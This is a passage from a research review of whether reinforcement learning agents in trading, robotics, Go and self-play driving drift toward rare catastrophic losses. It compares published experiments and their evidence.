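Without the penalty, agents made more money and took more risk in every market, including when they could offer 20 units. In the first market, profit rose by about a third while the standard deviation nearly tripled. The extra profit is not due to chance, given 10,000 test sessions. If profit was all that mattered, these agents were right to hold more inventory, so they are a case of the known gamble rather than of drift toward hidden risk. Cheridito and Weiss show the full distributions only as histograms, and the compulsory sale after ten minutes leaves little time for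 a ruinous position to build up.

The trade-off is less consistent in *Market Making Strategies with Reinforcement Learning* (Fernández Vicente, 2025), a doctoral thesis. Its penalty depends on the agent's inventory relative to its cash, so an agent with more cash may hold more shares. The agent returned 24.50% in testing with no penalty, 28.05% with a penalty strength of 0.2, 1.72% with a strength of 1, 5.60% with 1.5 and −0.18% with 5. Chance differences between training runs probably account for some of this unevenness, but a mild penalty on inventory evidently need not reduce profit much.

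An earlier experiment in the thesis bears more directly on hidden losses. Fernández Vicente trained an agent with no inventory control, compared ten copies saved at different points, and kept the one with the highest average reward. During training, the agent's results had ranged from a loss of $148,000 to a gain of $782,000. The chosen copy then competed against other learning agents in a new market. It gained $780,000 on average, but its worst result was a loss of $8.2 million, about 55 times the worst loss in training.

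That looks a lot like an agent selected for its average profit and exposed to a loss that never appeared in training. However, its best result was a $10.4 million gain, so the extremes grew on both sides, slightly more for gains than for losses. The competitors had also changed, which could explain the wider range even if selection had no effect. Running all ten saved copies in the new market would distinguish between the two explanations.

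Heavier losses can also come from poor learning. Ma (2025) argues in *Myopic Optimality* that reinforcement learning gives portfolio managers lower returns and a worse CVaR than methods that optimize one period at a time. Ma attributes this to random noise in the training updates, which leaves an error that further training doesn't remove. If that's right, an agent could end up with a fatter tail than a conventional strategy even though its reward never favoured one. Comparing the agent with a benchmark would not be enough to show whether the reward or poor learning was the cause.

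### A Bitcoin agent that collected funding

Borrageiro, Firoozye and Barucca (2022), in *The Recurrent Reinforcement Learning Crypto Agent*, trained an agent to trade a perpetual swap on the BitMEX exchange. This contract lets traders bet on the price of Bitcoin without owning any. An ordinary futures contract has an expiry date, which forces its price to meet that of the underlying asset. A perpetual swap never expires, so the exchange needs another way to keep its price close to Bitcoin's.

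It uses funding, a payment that traders make to each other every eight hours. When the swap costs more than Bitcoin, traders who have bought the swap generally pay those who have sold it, and the reverse happens when it costs less. The payment also includes a small adjustment for the difference between dollar and Bitcoin interest rates. At a rate of 0.03%, for example, a trader on the paying side with $10,000 of swaps would pay $3 each time, or about $3,300 over a year.

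Funding thus rewards traders for taking the less popular side. As with selling insurance, the income can arrive steadily for months while the trader remains exposed to a sudden loss, in this case from a jump in the price of Bitcoin. An agent rewarded for profit could learn to rely on this income.

This one earned a total return of about 350% over 1,684 days, a little over four and a half years. Borrageiro and colleagues write in their abstract that 71% of this "is down to funding profit", which would make the agent mainly a collector of funding. Their table of results shows otherwise. In percentage points of return:

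- price movements: about +333
- funding: +71
- trading costs and fees: −54
- total: +350

The price figure is the remainder after accounting for the other two. The 71 is therefore in percentage points, and funding contributed about a fifth of the total. Most of the money came from betting correctly on the direction of Bitcoin's price. The agent's average position was 0.41 during a period when Bitcoin rose a great deal. The scale runs from −1 for the largest possible bet on a fall to +1 for the largest possible bet on a rise.

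The agent's best day was a gain of 17.7%, and its worst was a loss of 15.5%, nearly six times the daily standard deviation of 2.7%. These figures suggest fat tails on both sides, as one would expect from someone who holds Bitcoin much of the time, although the loss on its own would also fit the profile of an insurance seller. Borrageiro and colleagues don't report skewness, and two extreme days can't determine it, so there is no basis for calling the strategy negatively skewed. Funding alone was also two-sided, adding 1.4% on its best day and costing 1.4% on its worst.

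The reward was μ − (λ/2)σ², the recent average profit minus a penalty for its variance, with λ (lambda) set to 0.00001. The designers also hand-coded a rule that closed the agent's position whenever its recent average profit fell below zero. This rule is roughly the opposite of the doubling strategies that some hedging agents learned.

Because the agent starts with random internal connections, the researchers repeated the experiment 250 times. Every run made money, with total returns between 65% and 502% and an average of 298%. The 350% run was in the top quarter. But all 250 runs used the same price history, so they only show how much returns varied with the random starting connections. They don't show how the agent would have done under other market conditions, including a disaster that didn't occur in those years.

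A before-and-after comparison also reveals little about the direction of drift here. The agent's adjustable weights started at zero, so its first position was zero and any trading would count as an increase in exposure. Publishing the daily returns and comparing their tail with that of holding Bitcoin would be more useful.

### A coin toss that ruins almost everyone

Rewarding average profit can also push an agent toward the opposite of selling disaster insurance, which is a bet that usually loses money over time but occasionally wins a great deal. In *Reinforcement learning with non-ergodic reward increments*, Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2023) gave an agent 100 units of money and let it choose what fraction to stake on each toss of a fair coin. Heads adds 50% of the stake and tails removes 40%.

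Staking everything gains 5% per toss on average. Each toss multiplies whatever is left from the one before, so one head and one tail, in either order, turn 100 into 100 × 1.5 × 0.6 = 90. After two tosses, the four equally likely results are 225, 90, 90 and 36. Their average is 110.25, but three of the four are below the starting amount.

The gap widens quickly. A player who stakes everything on each of 1,000 tosses needs at least 558 heads to finish ahead, and the chance of that is about 1 in 7,000. But the average over all possible games is 100 × 1.05^1000, a number with 24 digits, because a tiny fraction of players become extremely rich. Mathematicians call such a process non-ergodic because the average across many players differs from what a single player experiences over a long time.

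Baumann and colleagues trained the agent for 100,000 episodes with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, to maximize its expected return. They ran the trained agent 100 times for 1,000 tosses each. The median result was 0.00025, so the typical run lost practically everything, but the mean was 115. When they ran the same policy a million times, the mean rose to about 48,010 because the larger sample included some of the rare runs that made enormous gains.

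This policy's returns are positively skewed, because it usually ends in ruin but in rare cases makes a huge gain. A short test therefore makes it look worse than it is by the standard it was trained on, the opposite of the test's effect on a seller of disaster insurance. The policy resembles the lottery player, except that the ticket costs nearly everything the player owns.

The agent went bankrupt often enough that anyone who watched it play a handful of games would have seen it happen. It is still fair to criticize the objective for obscuring these losses, since it let a few fortunes outweigh thousands of bankruptcies.

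The remedy was to reward the change in the logarithm of the agent's money, which measures growth in proportion to what it already has. If F is the fraction staked, a head and a tail together multiply the money by

(1 + 0.5F)(1 − 0.4F) = 1 + 0.1F − 0.2F².

The money grows fastest at F = 0.25, by 1.25% every two tosses. An agent trained on the logarithmic reward finished with a median of 5,645 and a mean of 15,883 over 100 runs.

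*Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) describes a delivery robot whose payoff is much closer to disaster insurance. The robot earns 100 points per delivery, minus one for each time step. A direct route takes 10 steps but passes through a crowd, with a 1% chance per trip that someone destroys the robot. A safe route takes 20 steps. On a single trip, the direct route averages 0.99 × 90 ≈ 89 points and the safe route 80, so an agent scored one trip at a time should choose the direct route.

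Destruction also ends all future deliveries, but the score for a single trip leaves out that loss. Over n trips, the direct route earns an average total of 8,910 × (1 − 0.99^n) and the safe route earns 80n, so the safe route is ahead from the 23rd trip onward. More single-trip trials would not correct the choice, because the objective does not count the lost future deliveries. Baumann and colleagues did not train an agent on this hypothetical example.

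## Control agents trained where disasters are rare

In a simulator, an experimenter can set the odds of a disaster, train an agent on random trials and then calculate its policy's exact value. A trading agent's exposure, by contrast, is hard to measure because nobody knows the true odds of a market crash.

Several researchers have trained simulated robots in settings where disasters are rare. Their objectives include the full loss from a disaster, unlike the low-level CVaR objectives that led hedging agents to speculate. If these robots end up exposed to disasters, the cause must be the trials or the learning method.

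### How a rare event drops out of training

*Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events* (Frank, Mannor and Precup, 2008) uses the example of a telecommunications network linking ten North American cities. The owner earns money for delivered traffic and pays heavy penalties for undelivered traffic. Links cost $500,000 a mile, so the cheapest network has only nine, with a single route between any two cities. Each link fails about once every four years, for about 12 hours, and any failure cuts this network in two. A spare link protects against this, but it looks like a waste of money to anyone who has never seen a failure.

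In this model, a significant rare event occurs at each step with a small probability ε. The agent cannot influence ε, but its earlier choices affect how much harm the event does.

The remedy is importance sampling, which makes the event more common in the simulator and then weights the results to correct for the higher frequency. If an event has a true probability of 1% and the simulator produces it half the time, each simulated event gets a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, and each ordinary step gets a weight of 0.99/0.5 = 1.98. The average stays correct and is now based on many events instead of a handful. In the network task, the algorithm converged to a rate at which each link failed about every 54 days.

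Ordinary learning handled rare events poorly. In a smaller test, where the event had a 1 in 1,000 chance per step, Frank and colleagues gave the ordinary method 2,300 times as much data as their own method, and its estimates were still less accurate. But they only estimated the value of policies fixed in advance, so their experiments cannot show whether agents drift toward hidden tail exposure.

An agent that is still learning faces a further problem, because it acts on its estimates as it forms them. Most of the agents in this section use policy gradient methods. After each batch of episodes, these methods estimate the gradient, the direction of policy change that would raise the average return fastest, and move the policy a short way in that direction.

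Suppose a disaster has a 1% chance per episode and each batch has 20 episodes. About 82% of batches contain no disaster, and they produce the same updates as if the disaster could not happen. If speed earns more reward when there is no disaster, these updates make the agent faster.

In principle, the other 18% of batches make up for this, because a huge loss produces a huge gradient. One obstacle is noise. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) proves that if a reward is nonzero only when an event of probability ε occurs, the signal-to-noise ratio of the gradient from one episode is at most √ε. The paper is about language models that rarely solve a task, but the proof also applies to a rare loss. If ε is 1%, the ratio is at most 0.1, so it takes at least 100 episodes for the signal to match the noise.

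The other obstacle is that TRPO (trust region policy optimization), a standard policy gradient method, limits how far each update can change the policy. This makes training more stable, but a batch with a disaster may then move the policy away from the hazard no further than an ordinary batch moves it toward the hazard, however severe the disaster. If 82% of updates point toward the hazard and 18% point away, the policy will tend to move toward it.

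### A robot arm that might hit a wall

In *Alternating Optimisation and Quadrature for Robust Control*, Paul, Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues (2016) tested learning methods on a simulated robot arm with three joints. The agent chooses the joint angles, and its score depends on how close the arm's tip gets to a target.

Two versions of the task include a hazard. In one, the robot is unsure of its own location, and there may be a wall in the way. The pose that reaches the target exactly has a 12% chance of hitting the wall. In the other, the first joint has a 5% chance of breaking at any angle in the middle 40% of its range, and the pose that defines the target puts the joint in that middle part. Collisions and breaks both carry a very large penalty.

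The researchers compared their own method, ALOQ, with TRPO and with Reinforce, an older and simpler policy gradient method. ALOQ builds a statistical model that predicts the cost of any pose under any conditions and uses it to choose which conditions to simulate next, so it can simulate a wall without waiting for one to occur by chance. The table shows the median expected cost of the final policies over 20 runs.

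| Method | Possible wall | Breakable joint |
|---|---|---|
| ALOQ | 8.9 | 7.7 |
| Reinforce | 32.3 | 94.5 |
| TRPO | 28.3 | 148.0 |

Reinforce and TRPO generally need a lot of data, so Paul and colleagues also gave them 10,000 trials, in 2,000 batches of five. Both methods solved the tasks when there was no hazard, but with one they quickly settled on poor policies and did not improve after the first 1,000 trials. In the wall task, TRPO's final policy had a relatively high probability of a collision.

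Paul and colleagues explain that the agents did not experience the rare events often enough. They can't mean never, since an arm that kept its first joint in the dangerous range for all 10,000 trials would have broken it about 500 times. But 77% of batches of five trials would have contained no breaks, so TRPO's limit on each update might explain why it didn't learn from the breaks that did occur.

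Reinforce has no such limit but also got stuck, possibly because it stopped exploring. A policy gradient agent tries fewer alternatives as it becomes more certain of an action, and an agent that always puts the arm in nearly the same pose can break it hundreds of times without finding a safer one. The researchers did not test either explanation.

It is also unclear whether training made these agents more exposed. Moving toward the target would have taken the arm into the dangerous range, which suggests that training did increase exposure. However, an arm whose first joint started at a random angle would already have had a 40% chance of being in that range. Paul and colleagues chart the expected cost during training, but not the probability of a collision or a break.

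### A policy tuned to the likeliest friction

In a third version of the task, the agent sets the torque on each joint under an unknown amount of friction. The joint's angle is the torque divided by a friction setting between 0.5 and 1, and an angle above 1 damages the joint. For example, a torque of 0.7 gives a safe angle of 0.875 if the setting is 0.8, but it damages the joint if the setting is 0.65.

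The researchers first used a few simulated trials to estimate how probable each friction setting was. They then computed three policies:

- The *likeliest-friction policy* is the best one for the single most probable setting.
- The *robust policy* comes from ALOQ and aims for the lowest average cost over all plausible settings.
- The *random-sampling policy* has the same aim as the robust policy, but its algorithm tries out settings at random instead of choosing informative ones.

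They tested each policy on 1,000 settings drawn from the estimated distribution.

| Policy | Average cost | Cost below 20 | Cost from 20 to 70 | Cost of 70 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust | 19.82 | 61.3% | 38.5% | 0.2% |
| Likeliest-friction | 28.76 | 67.1% | 28.7% | 4.2% |
| Random-sampling | 25.95 | none | 94.5% | 5.5% |

The likeliest-friction policy achieved a low cost more often than the robust one, but it incurred severe costs about 20 times as often, and its average cost was 45% higher. In a test of 20 trials, it would have a 42% chance of incurring no severe costs, in which case it would probably look like the better policy. Selling disaster insurance, or no longer buying it, produces a similar pattern. The robust policy presumably keeps a margin of safety that slightly raises its cost in most trials, and the likeliest-friction policy does without it.

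The random-sampling policy had the most severe costs of the three, but it doesn't fit this profile because it never achieved a low cost. It would look mediocre even in a short test without any damage. Its algorithm had failed to find a good policy, whereas the likeliest-friction policy's exposure to rare trials brought some benefit in ordinary ones.

The policy optimized for the most likely friction setting is still weak evidence of drift. An optimizer chose the torques, but the researchers limited it to that one setting, so they caused the blind spot. They also measured only the final policy, not how its exposure developed.

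### The half-cheetah and the ant

Paul, Osborne and Whiteson (2019), in *Fingerprint Policy Optimisation for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, moved on to neural networks that control simulated walking robots. They used TRPO to train two popular ones, a two-legged runner called the half-cheetah and the four-legged ant, and varied how often the rare condition appeared in training. Their method, FPO, keeps adjusting this frequency to whatever it predicts will improve the policy most at the next update.

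The half-cheetah's task was to run at a speed of 2 in 98% of episodes. In the other 2%, the target speed was 4, and reaching it earned a large bonus. In the ant's task, going faster than 2 carried a 5% chance of damage, which brought a large penalty and ended the episode. These are the median expected returns of the final policies over ten runs, calculated with the true probabilities:

| How often training included the rare condition | Half-cheetah | Ant |
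|---|---|---|
| At its true rate (standard training) | 1,071 | −1,669 |
| In every batch, weighted by its true probability | 2,796 | 273 |
| At a random rate, redrawn for each batch | 2,133 | 576 |
| At a rate chosen by FPO | 5,464 | 674 |

The half-cheetah with standard training ran at a speed close to 2 and ignored the bonus. The same mechanism hides disasters, but here the agent missed a rare gain, so this is not a case of tail exposure.

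The ant is a much better candidate for drift toward hidden tail exposure. Its expected return under standard training dropped sharply after about 750 updates. Paul and colleagues attribute the drop to the learned policies pushing the ant past a speed of 2. By the end of training, the ant exceeded that speed about half the time.

The paper does not give the size of the penalty, but we can estimate it. If the simulator sets once per episode whether speeding causes damage, as the paper's general set-up implies, then 5% of episodes must bring the average down to −1,669. Assuming the ant's undamaged episodes earned a positive return, a damaged one must have scored about −33,000 or worse. That would cancel the return from about 50 episodes of the best policy in the table.

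The method in the table's second row had the same objective as standard training and gave the damage the same 5% weight, but it included the rare condition in every update. Its median return was 273, compared with −1,669 for standard training. Standard training therefore failed because of how the hazard appeared in its batches, not because of its objective.

A more cautious objective did not solve the problem either. EPOpt trains only on the worst-scoring episodes in each batch, which in effect optimizes CVaR, but its ant also sped up and finished with a median of −1,607. Training on the worst episodes helps little when most batches contain no disaster.

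The simplest successful remedy was to exaggerate the danger. Paul and colleagues fixed the probability of damage at values from 30% to 70% throughout training, and in every case the ant eventually did about as well as with FPO. This works because the best policy is to stay below a speed of 2 whether the risk is 5% or 50%. Where the best policy is to accept some risk, exaggerating the danger without a correction would make an agent too cautious.

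In another test, an agent walks toward a cliff edge. It earns more the further it goes, and it loses 5,000 if it falls. The edge moves between episodes, and the chance that it lies closer than 1 + x is x², so walking to 1.1 carries a 1% risk and walking to 1.2 a 4% risk. Standard training gave a median return of −136, compared with 442 for FPO. Results from standard training also varied widely. A quarter of runs scored below −1,479 and a quarter above 243, so some runs did learn to keep a reasonable distance. EPOpt did better here than it had with the ant, with a median of 282.

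A drop in performance during training doesn't by itself show that an agent has become exposed to rare losses. In *Zero Collapse*, Kumar, Areyan Viqueira and Greenwald (2026) trained agents to bid in repeated auctions. Some improved at first and then got stuck at a reward near zero, because they rarely sampled the outcomes they could have learned from. This was a steady, visible failure rather than a rare large loss. The ant's case is different because its speed links the drop directly to the hazard.

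### Extrapolating from moderate losses

Many agents learn from historical data or from simulators in which nobody knows how to trigger a disaster. In *Catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning with extreme-value-theory-based policy gradients*, Davar, Godin and Garrido (2024) try to infer the size of the worst losses from moderately bad ones.

Suppose an agent minimizes CVaR at the 99.8% level, using 2,000 episodes per update. The usual estimate averages the losses in the worst 0.2% of episodes, which is only four episodes. If losses are very uneven, this estimate will usually be below the true average and occasionally far above it.

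Extreme value theory says that for many distributions, the losses above a high threshold u approximately follow a generalized Pareto distribution. This has two parameters, a scale σ and a shape ξ (xi), where a larger ξ means a fatter tail. After estimating both from all the losses above u, one can calculate

CVaR ≈ u + σ/(1 − ξ) × (1 + (s^ξ − 1)/ξ),

where s is the share of losses above u divided by the share that CVaR averages. For example, let u be 10, with 10% of losses above it, σ = 4 and ξ = 0.4. Then s = 0.1/0.002 = 50, and CVaR is about 80. The estimate draws on 200 episodes instead of four.

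Davar and colleagues applied this extreme-value method to the sale of a six-month call option. The agent had to learn only how much protection to buy in the form of other, expensive options. A calculation with a million simulated price paths per candidate policy showed that the agent should cover about 60% of a standard measure of its risk. The agent's objective was CVaR at 99.9%, so with 1,000 paths per update, the usual estimate depended on a single path. The extreme-value method came much closer to the right answer, but its advantage was smaller with 10,000 paths.

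If scarce data pushes agents toward hidden tail exposure, the agents trained with the usual estimate should have bought too little protection. The published results give the size of their errors but not the direction, so they don't show whether this happened. All the agents started with no protection, so any they learned to buy reduced their exposure.

*Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* (Pérez Mendoza and Godin, 2026) extended the method to neural networks. Agents trained with the extreme-value estimate hedged much like agents trained with the usual estimate under normal conditions, but lost less in extreme scenarios. Ordinary tests could therefore miss a difference in tail exposure between two hedging agents. But the study compared two training methods, and it does not show that either agent became more exposed during training.

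The method also assumes that moderate losses are some guide to extreme ones. That is reasonable for an option seller, whose losses grow steadily as the price moves. But a robot's joint may work perfectly until it breaks, and in that case no amount of data from ordinary trials would show how bad a break would be.

### The circularity problem

Even when a simulator can produce disasters on demand, someone has to choose which ones to simulate, and the right choice depends on the policy. Damage at high speed, for example, matters only if the policy makes the ant run fast. *Adaptive Importance Sampling for Efficient Stochastic Root Finding and Quantile Estimation* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) describes this as a circular problem, because choosing a good sampling method requires knowing the solution that the sampling is supposed to find. The paper proposes repeatedly choosing the sampling method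 that would suit the current solution and then updating the solution.

Lam and Meesena (2026), in *Safe Start*, show that this may not be enough. Even with excellent sampling, gradient methods can take an impractically long time if they start from a risky policy. One of the functions they analyse, with a parameter set to 20, illustrates the difficulty. Let x be an agent's level of caution, and let its total cost be

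x + e^(20 − x).

The first term is the loss from caution and the second is the expected loss from disasters. The total is lowest at x = 20.

At x = 0, a small increase in caution reduces the cost at a rate of about 485 million per unit, so an update with a step size of 1 sends x to about 485 million. The slope there is only 1, so the agent needs about 485 million more updates to return. A step size of 0.00000001 avoids the leap, but progress slows as the danger decreases, and the agent needs about 46 million updates to reach even x = 19. An agent that starts at x = 30 with a step size of 0.1 gets very close to 20 in about 120 updates.

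Lam and Meesena found the same pattern when they optimized an investment portfolio for CVaR at the 99.999% level. The algorithm found a nearly optimal portfolio only when it had both a safe start and targeted sampling. With both, it succeeded in at least 98 of 100 runs at two of the six step sizes they tried.

They also trained a neural network to classify telescope images despite random noise. Plain gradient descent couldn't make the network reliable enough when training started from a version trained only for ordinary accuracy. Adam, an algorithm that rescales each update, succeeded at some step sizes. Restraining large updates evidently helps when the training data already contains enough failures, but it may hurt when most batches contain none.

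Neither experiment involved reinforcement learning agents, and the theory predicts that an exposed policy will be hard to repair, not that a safe policy will become exposed. The theory is still relevant to the ant, which in effect started out safe because its early policies were too slow to risk damage. The ant lost that safety under standard training because the training did not sample the hazard well enough.

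### Rising exposure or slow learning

The four conditions separate these experiments fairly clearly.

| Agent | Exposure | Concealment | Learning | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm with a wall or breakable joint | Yes | Partly: most or about half of batches may lack the loss | Yes | Not reported |
| Arm tuned to the likeliest friction | Yes | Yes: the optimizer saw one setting | Yes | Not measured |
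| Half-cheetah | No: it misses a gain | No: only a gain is hidden | Yes | No |
| Ant with standard training | Yes | Yes, from many updates | Yes | Yes: exposure rose |
| Option hedger with few paths | Yes | Yes: one path decides the estimate | Yes | Probably fell |

The ant under standard training is the only agent here that meets all four. Its exposure to damage was negligible while it was slow and rose as training made it faster, and the researchers tracked its true expected return throughout. The result was consistent across runs, with the middle half of the final returns between −1,747 and −1,585.

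The researchers planted the hazard in the environment, not in the policy, so the ant could have stayed slow, as it did with other training methods. The experiment therefore shows that standard training can produce drift. But they put the danger exactly where the reward for speed would lead an agent, and they made the penalty large enough that speeding was a bad choice overall, so we can learn almost nothing from the experiment about how often standard training produces drift in tasks that nobody designed for the purpose.

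The ant's exposure was also fairly easy to detect. If a fast ant has a 5% chance of damage per episode, a 50-episode test would show damage at least once 92% of the time. The updates gave the loss too little weight, but a developer who tested the finished agent would probably have noticed the risk. A disaster with a probability of 1 in 10,000 would be much harder to find, and none of these researchers trained a robot on one.

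## Rare failures of driving, walking and game-playing agents

The ant's hazard was planted and fairly common. Other agents fail far less often, in tasks with no planted hazard. Such a failure may be residual, meaning that training has made it rarer but not removed it. To distinguish it from drift, we need to know how the agent failed earlier in training.

### One fall in 110,000 episodes

In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) studied two kinds of simulated agent and tested five of each. One kind controlled a humanoid body and earned reward for standing up without falling. The other drove a car around randomly generated tracks and earned reward for making progress without crashing. Any fall or collision with a wall counted as a failure.

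The median humanoid agent fell once in 110,000 episodes, after fewer than 300,000 episodes of training. By the surgeons' rule, a tester would need about 3 × 110,000 = 330,000 random episodes for a 95% chance of seeing at least one fall, which is more episodes than the agent had in training. A tester who ran 1,000 episodes would have a 99% chance of seeing no falls. The median driving agent crashed about once in 1,000 episodes.

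To find failures faster, the researchers trained a second neural network to predict how likely an agent was to fail from a given starting condition, such as a pose for the humanoid or a track for the car. The finished humanoid fell too rarely to provide examples, so they trained the predictor on records from the agent's training, when it was weaker and failed more often.

A simplified formula shows why this can work:

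probability of failure = difficulty of the start × fragility of the agent.

Suppose an early agent fails once in 100 episodes and the final agent fails once in 100,000. Over the same number of episodes, the early agent produces 1,000 times as many failures, so the predictor can learn which starting conditions are difficult. Its predicted failure rates may still be wrong for the final agent, but they are all off by the same factor, so the ranking of starting conditions doesn't change.

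To search for a failure, the tester draws many random starts, runs the agent only from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeats until the agent fails. The table gives the median number of episodes needed to find one failure.

| Agent | Random testing | With the predictor | Median speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 1,000 | 5 | 198 times |
| Humanoid | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100 times |

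In the median case, random testing took an average of 77 hours to find a failure in the humanoid agent. The guided search took 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor.

Uesato and colleagues also tried a simpler method, rerunning every start that had caused a fall during training. In the median case, this found a fall after about 10,000 episodes. But one of the five humanoids no longer fell from any of these starts, so a developer who used them as the safety test would have passed it even though it still fell from others.

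To estimate how often failures occur, and not just find one, the researchers combined the predictor with importance sampling. They drew random starts and kept each one with a probability equal to the square root of its predicted risk. A start with a predicted risk of 1% had a 10% chance of being kept, and a start with a risk of one in a million had a 0.1% chance. Failures from the second start then counted 100 times as much as failures from the first, because it was 100 times less likely to be kept. This method needed 15,000 episodes to estimate the humanoid's failure rate to within a factor of three with 95% reliability, while random testing needed 510,000. For the driving agent, the figures were 750 and 11,000.

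### Were the falls left over or new?

These agents meet the *exposure* condition if we take a fall to be as serious as the researchers intend, and the humanoid's falls were too rare for a normal test to reveal. But the evidence on *direction* points away from drift. Uesato and colleagues report that agents earlier in training typically fail more often, "but in related ways". A fall is equally bad at any stage of training, so if falls became rarer, exposure went down.

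The predictor's success supports this. It learned only from earlier agents, so it could find the final agent's failures only if they began from starts like those where earlier agents had failed. But a quick search could succeed by finding a few old weaknesses and missing many new ones. The estimates of the failure rate are a stricter test. If most falls had come from starts that looked safe in the earlier records, the estimates would usually have been far too low. The estimates held up when the researchers checked them against 20 million random humanoid episodes.

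The humanoid therefore resembles the walking robot that hasn't finished learning. As its falls became rarer, training also had fewer of them to learn from, which may explain why the last ones were so persistent. (An agent can also relearn a mistake once it stops meeting it, but that is a different cause of rare failure.)

### Choosing among clean records

In another experiment, Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of the humanoid, saved at regular intervals after the earliest stage of training, to pick the most reliable one. After 500,000 random test episodes, 36 of the 50 had never fallen, so random testing could not rank those 36.

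A tie among the 36 policies gives the tester no reason to prefer a fragile one, so choosing among them doesn't select for hidden fragility the way keeping the luckiest of ten copies of policy A does. A tester who picks at random gets, on average, the group's average failure rate.

If the 50 versions shared the 500,000 episodes equally, each had 10,000. A version that falls once in 110,000 episodes would then have a 91% chance of a clean record, compared with 37% for one that falls once in 10,000. The versions tied with clean records are therefore somewhat safer as a group than the original 50. But random testing still missed a better choice, because the predictor helped the researchers choose a version more than three times as reliable.

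But testing can favor a fragile policy if its fragility also raises its score. Policy A beat the safer policy B in most 50-trial tests because it earned more whenever its rare loss didn't occur. If the two had earned the same on ordinary trials, a tester would have picked A at most half the time.

There is little obvious reason for a humanoid to become fragile when it is rewarded for standing, but a driving agent might, because it is rewarded for progress and faster driving is probably riskier. The comparison of saved versions covered only the humanoid. Repeating it with the driving agents, and plotting each version's speed against its crash rate, would test directly for drift.

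### Losing positions in Go

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and a player captures a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. KataGo, a program far stronger than any human, learned mainly by playing against itself (self-play). Before each move it searches possible continuations, and the number of "visits" measures how much it searches.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program, called an adversary, solely to beat KataGo. Their first adversary led KataGo to end the game too early. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo didn't search, but a hand-written rule about when KataGo may pass stopped it completely.

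The researchers then trained another adversary against the protected program. This one gets KataGo to build a large group of stones that forms a closed loop, then slowly surrounds the group. KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. A human who had played for only a few months might have seen the danger. The adversary otherwise plays poorly and loses to amateurs. A Go expert on the team learned the trick from its games and beat a top-ranked KataGo program more than 90% of the time without computer help.

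KataGo's developer responded by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions with such loops. The original adversary then won none of 50 games against an improved version using 32 search visits per move. But the adversary started winning again after Wang and colleagues trained it further against the improved program.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested later versions of KataGo and two more defences. One defence trained KataGo for nine rounds, against newer adversaries each time. The other was a new Go program built on a vision transformer, a different type of neural network. The table combines results from both studies.

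| Program under attack | Attack | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | Loop | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| KataGo, 2022 | Loop | 10 million | 72% |
| Trained on loops, May 2023 | Loop, retrained | 4,096 | 47% |
| Trained on loops, December 2023 | Loop, retrained | 4,096 | 65% |
| Trained on loops, December 2023 | "Gift" of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Trained on loops, May 2024 | Loop, retrained | 65,536 | 56% |
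| After nine rounds of defence | Loop, final round | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds of defence | Loop, new adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Loop, retrained | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences made attacks harder. The new adversary that won 81% of games against the nine-round program at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096 visits. But each defence failed against an adversary trained specifically to beat it. Since the vision transformer had the same weakness, Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause. A program that plays only against itself has little chance to discover a blind spot, because its opponent has the same one.

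This fits *concealment* from the sample well. The objective counts every lost game in full, but loops are normally very rare, so self-play provided few examples. Whether the flaw counts as tail *exposure* depends on the opponent. In ordinary games it hardly matters, and a loss to a loop is no worse than any other loss. Against an opponent who knows how to exploit it, KataGo loses most games, so the loss isn't rare.

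Wang and colleagues also provide evidence on the direction of drift. They tested their adversaries against an early version of KataGo, saved less than a quarter of the way through its training. Attacks that beat the latest version did not work well against this early one. The team's expert studied a sample of games from partway through the adversary's training, when the adversary mostly attacked large groups that weren't loops. When far ahead, the early KataGo often played unnecessary defensive moves, even when other moves would have gained more points. Some of these defensive moves happened to save its group.

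The best hint of drift in the Go experiments is a stronger player dropping defensive moves that are usually unnecessary, which is a bit like an agent cancelling its insurance. Such a move gives up a few points in nearly every game and saves the player only in a rare kind of position. If self-play rarely produced those positions, training would tend to remove the habit.

But this is only a hint, because the explanation is a hypothesis based on a few games per stage. The early version also had many weaknesses, and the adversary quickly learned to beat it with other attacks, then lost some of that ability while training against later versions. Different stages of KataGo's training may just have different flaws. A fair test would be to train a new adversary against each saved version, with the same computing budget, and compare how often each adversary wins. If later versions were easier to beat,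 KataGo would meet the condition of direction.

### Cars that learned from copies of themselves

Driving agents can also learn by self-play, sharing simulated roads with copies of themselves. The largest such experiment is Gigaflow, which Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) describe in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*. One neural network controlled every car, truck, cyclist and pedestrian, and together they covered 1.6 billion km in training.

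In a long simulated test, the trained agents averaged more than 3 million km between incidents, or 17.5 years of continuous driving. U.S. drivers average about 829,000 km per police-reported crash. The comparison favors the agents because the researchers reduced the simulator's random noise, let the agents adjust their driving more often, and set all of them to put safety first. Every other road user was also a copy of the same policy.

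The agents also did well among cars that followed a simple driving formula. In 44,097 short scenarios based on real roads, they had 187 collisions, and the researchers judged only five of these to be both avoidable and the agent's fault.

As with the humanoid, training appears to have reduced exposure. In a test where several highway lanes merge into one, early versions left their lanes and crashed, while later ones all got through safely. The training method may have helped with rare events. As agents improve, more of their experience is uneventful driving, so the researchers discarded up to 80% of the moments from which the network had least to learn. Surprises then made up a larger share of the training data, where routine driving would otherwise tend to outweigh them.

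In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) tried to achieve results similar to Gigaflow's on a map of Tartu, Estonia, with much smaller networks and less training. Their agents scored far worse on standard tests, but the failures are informative.

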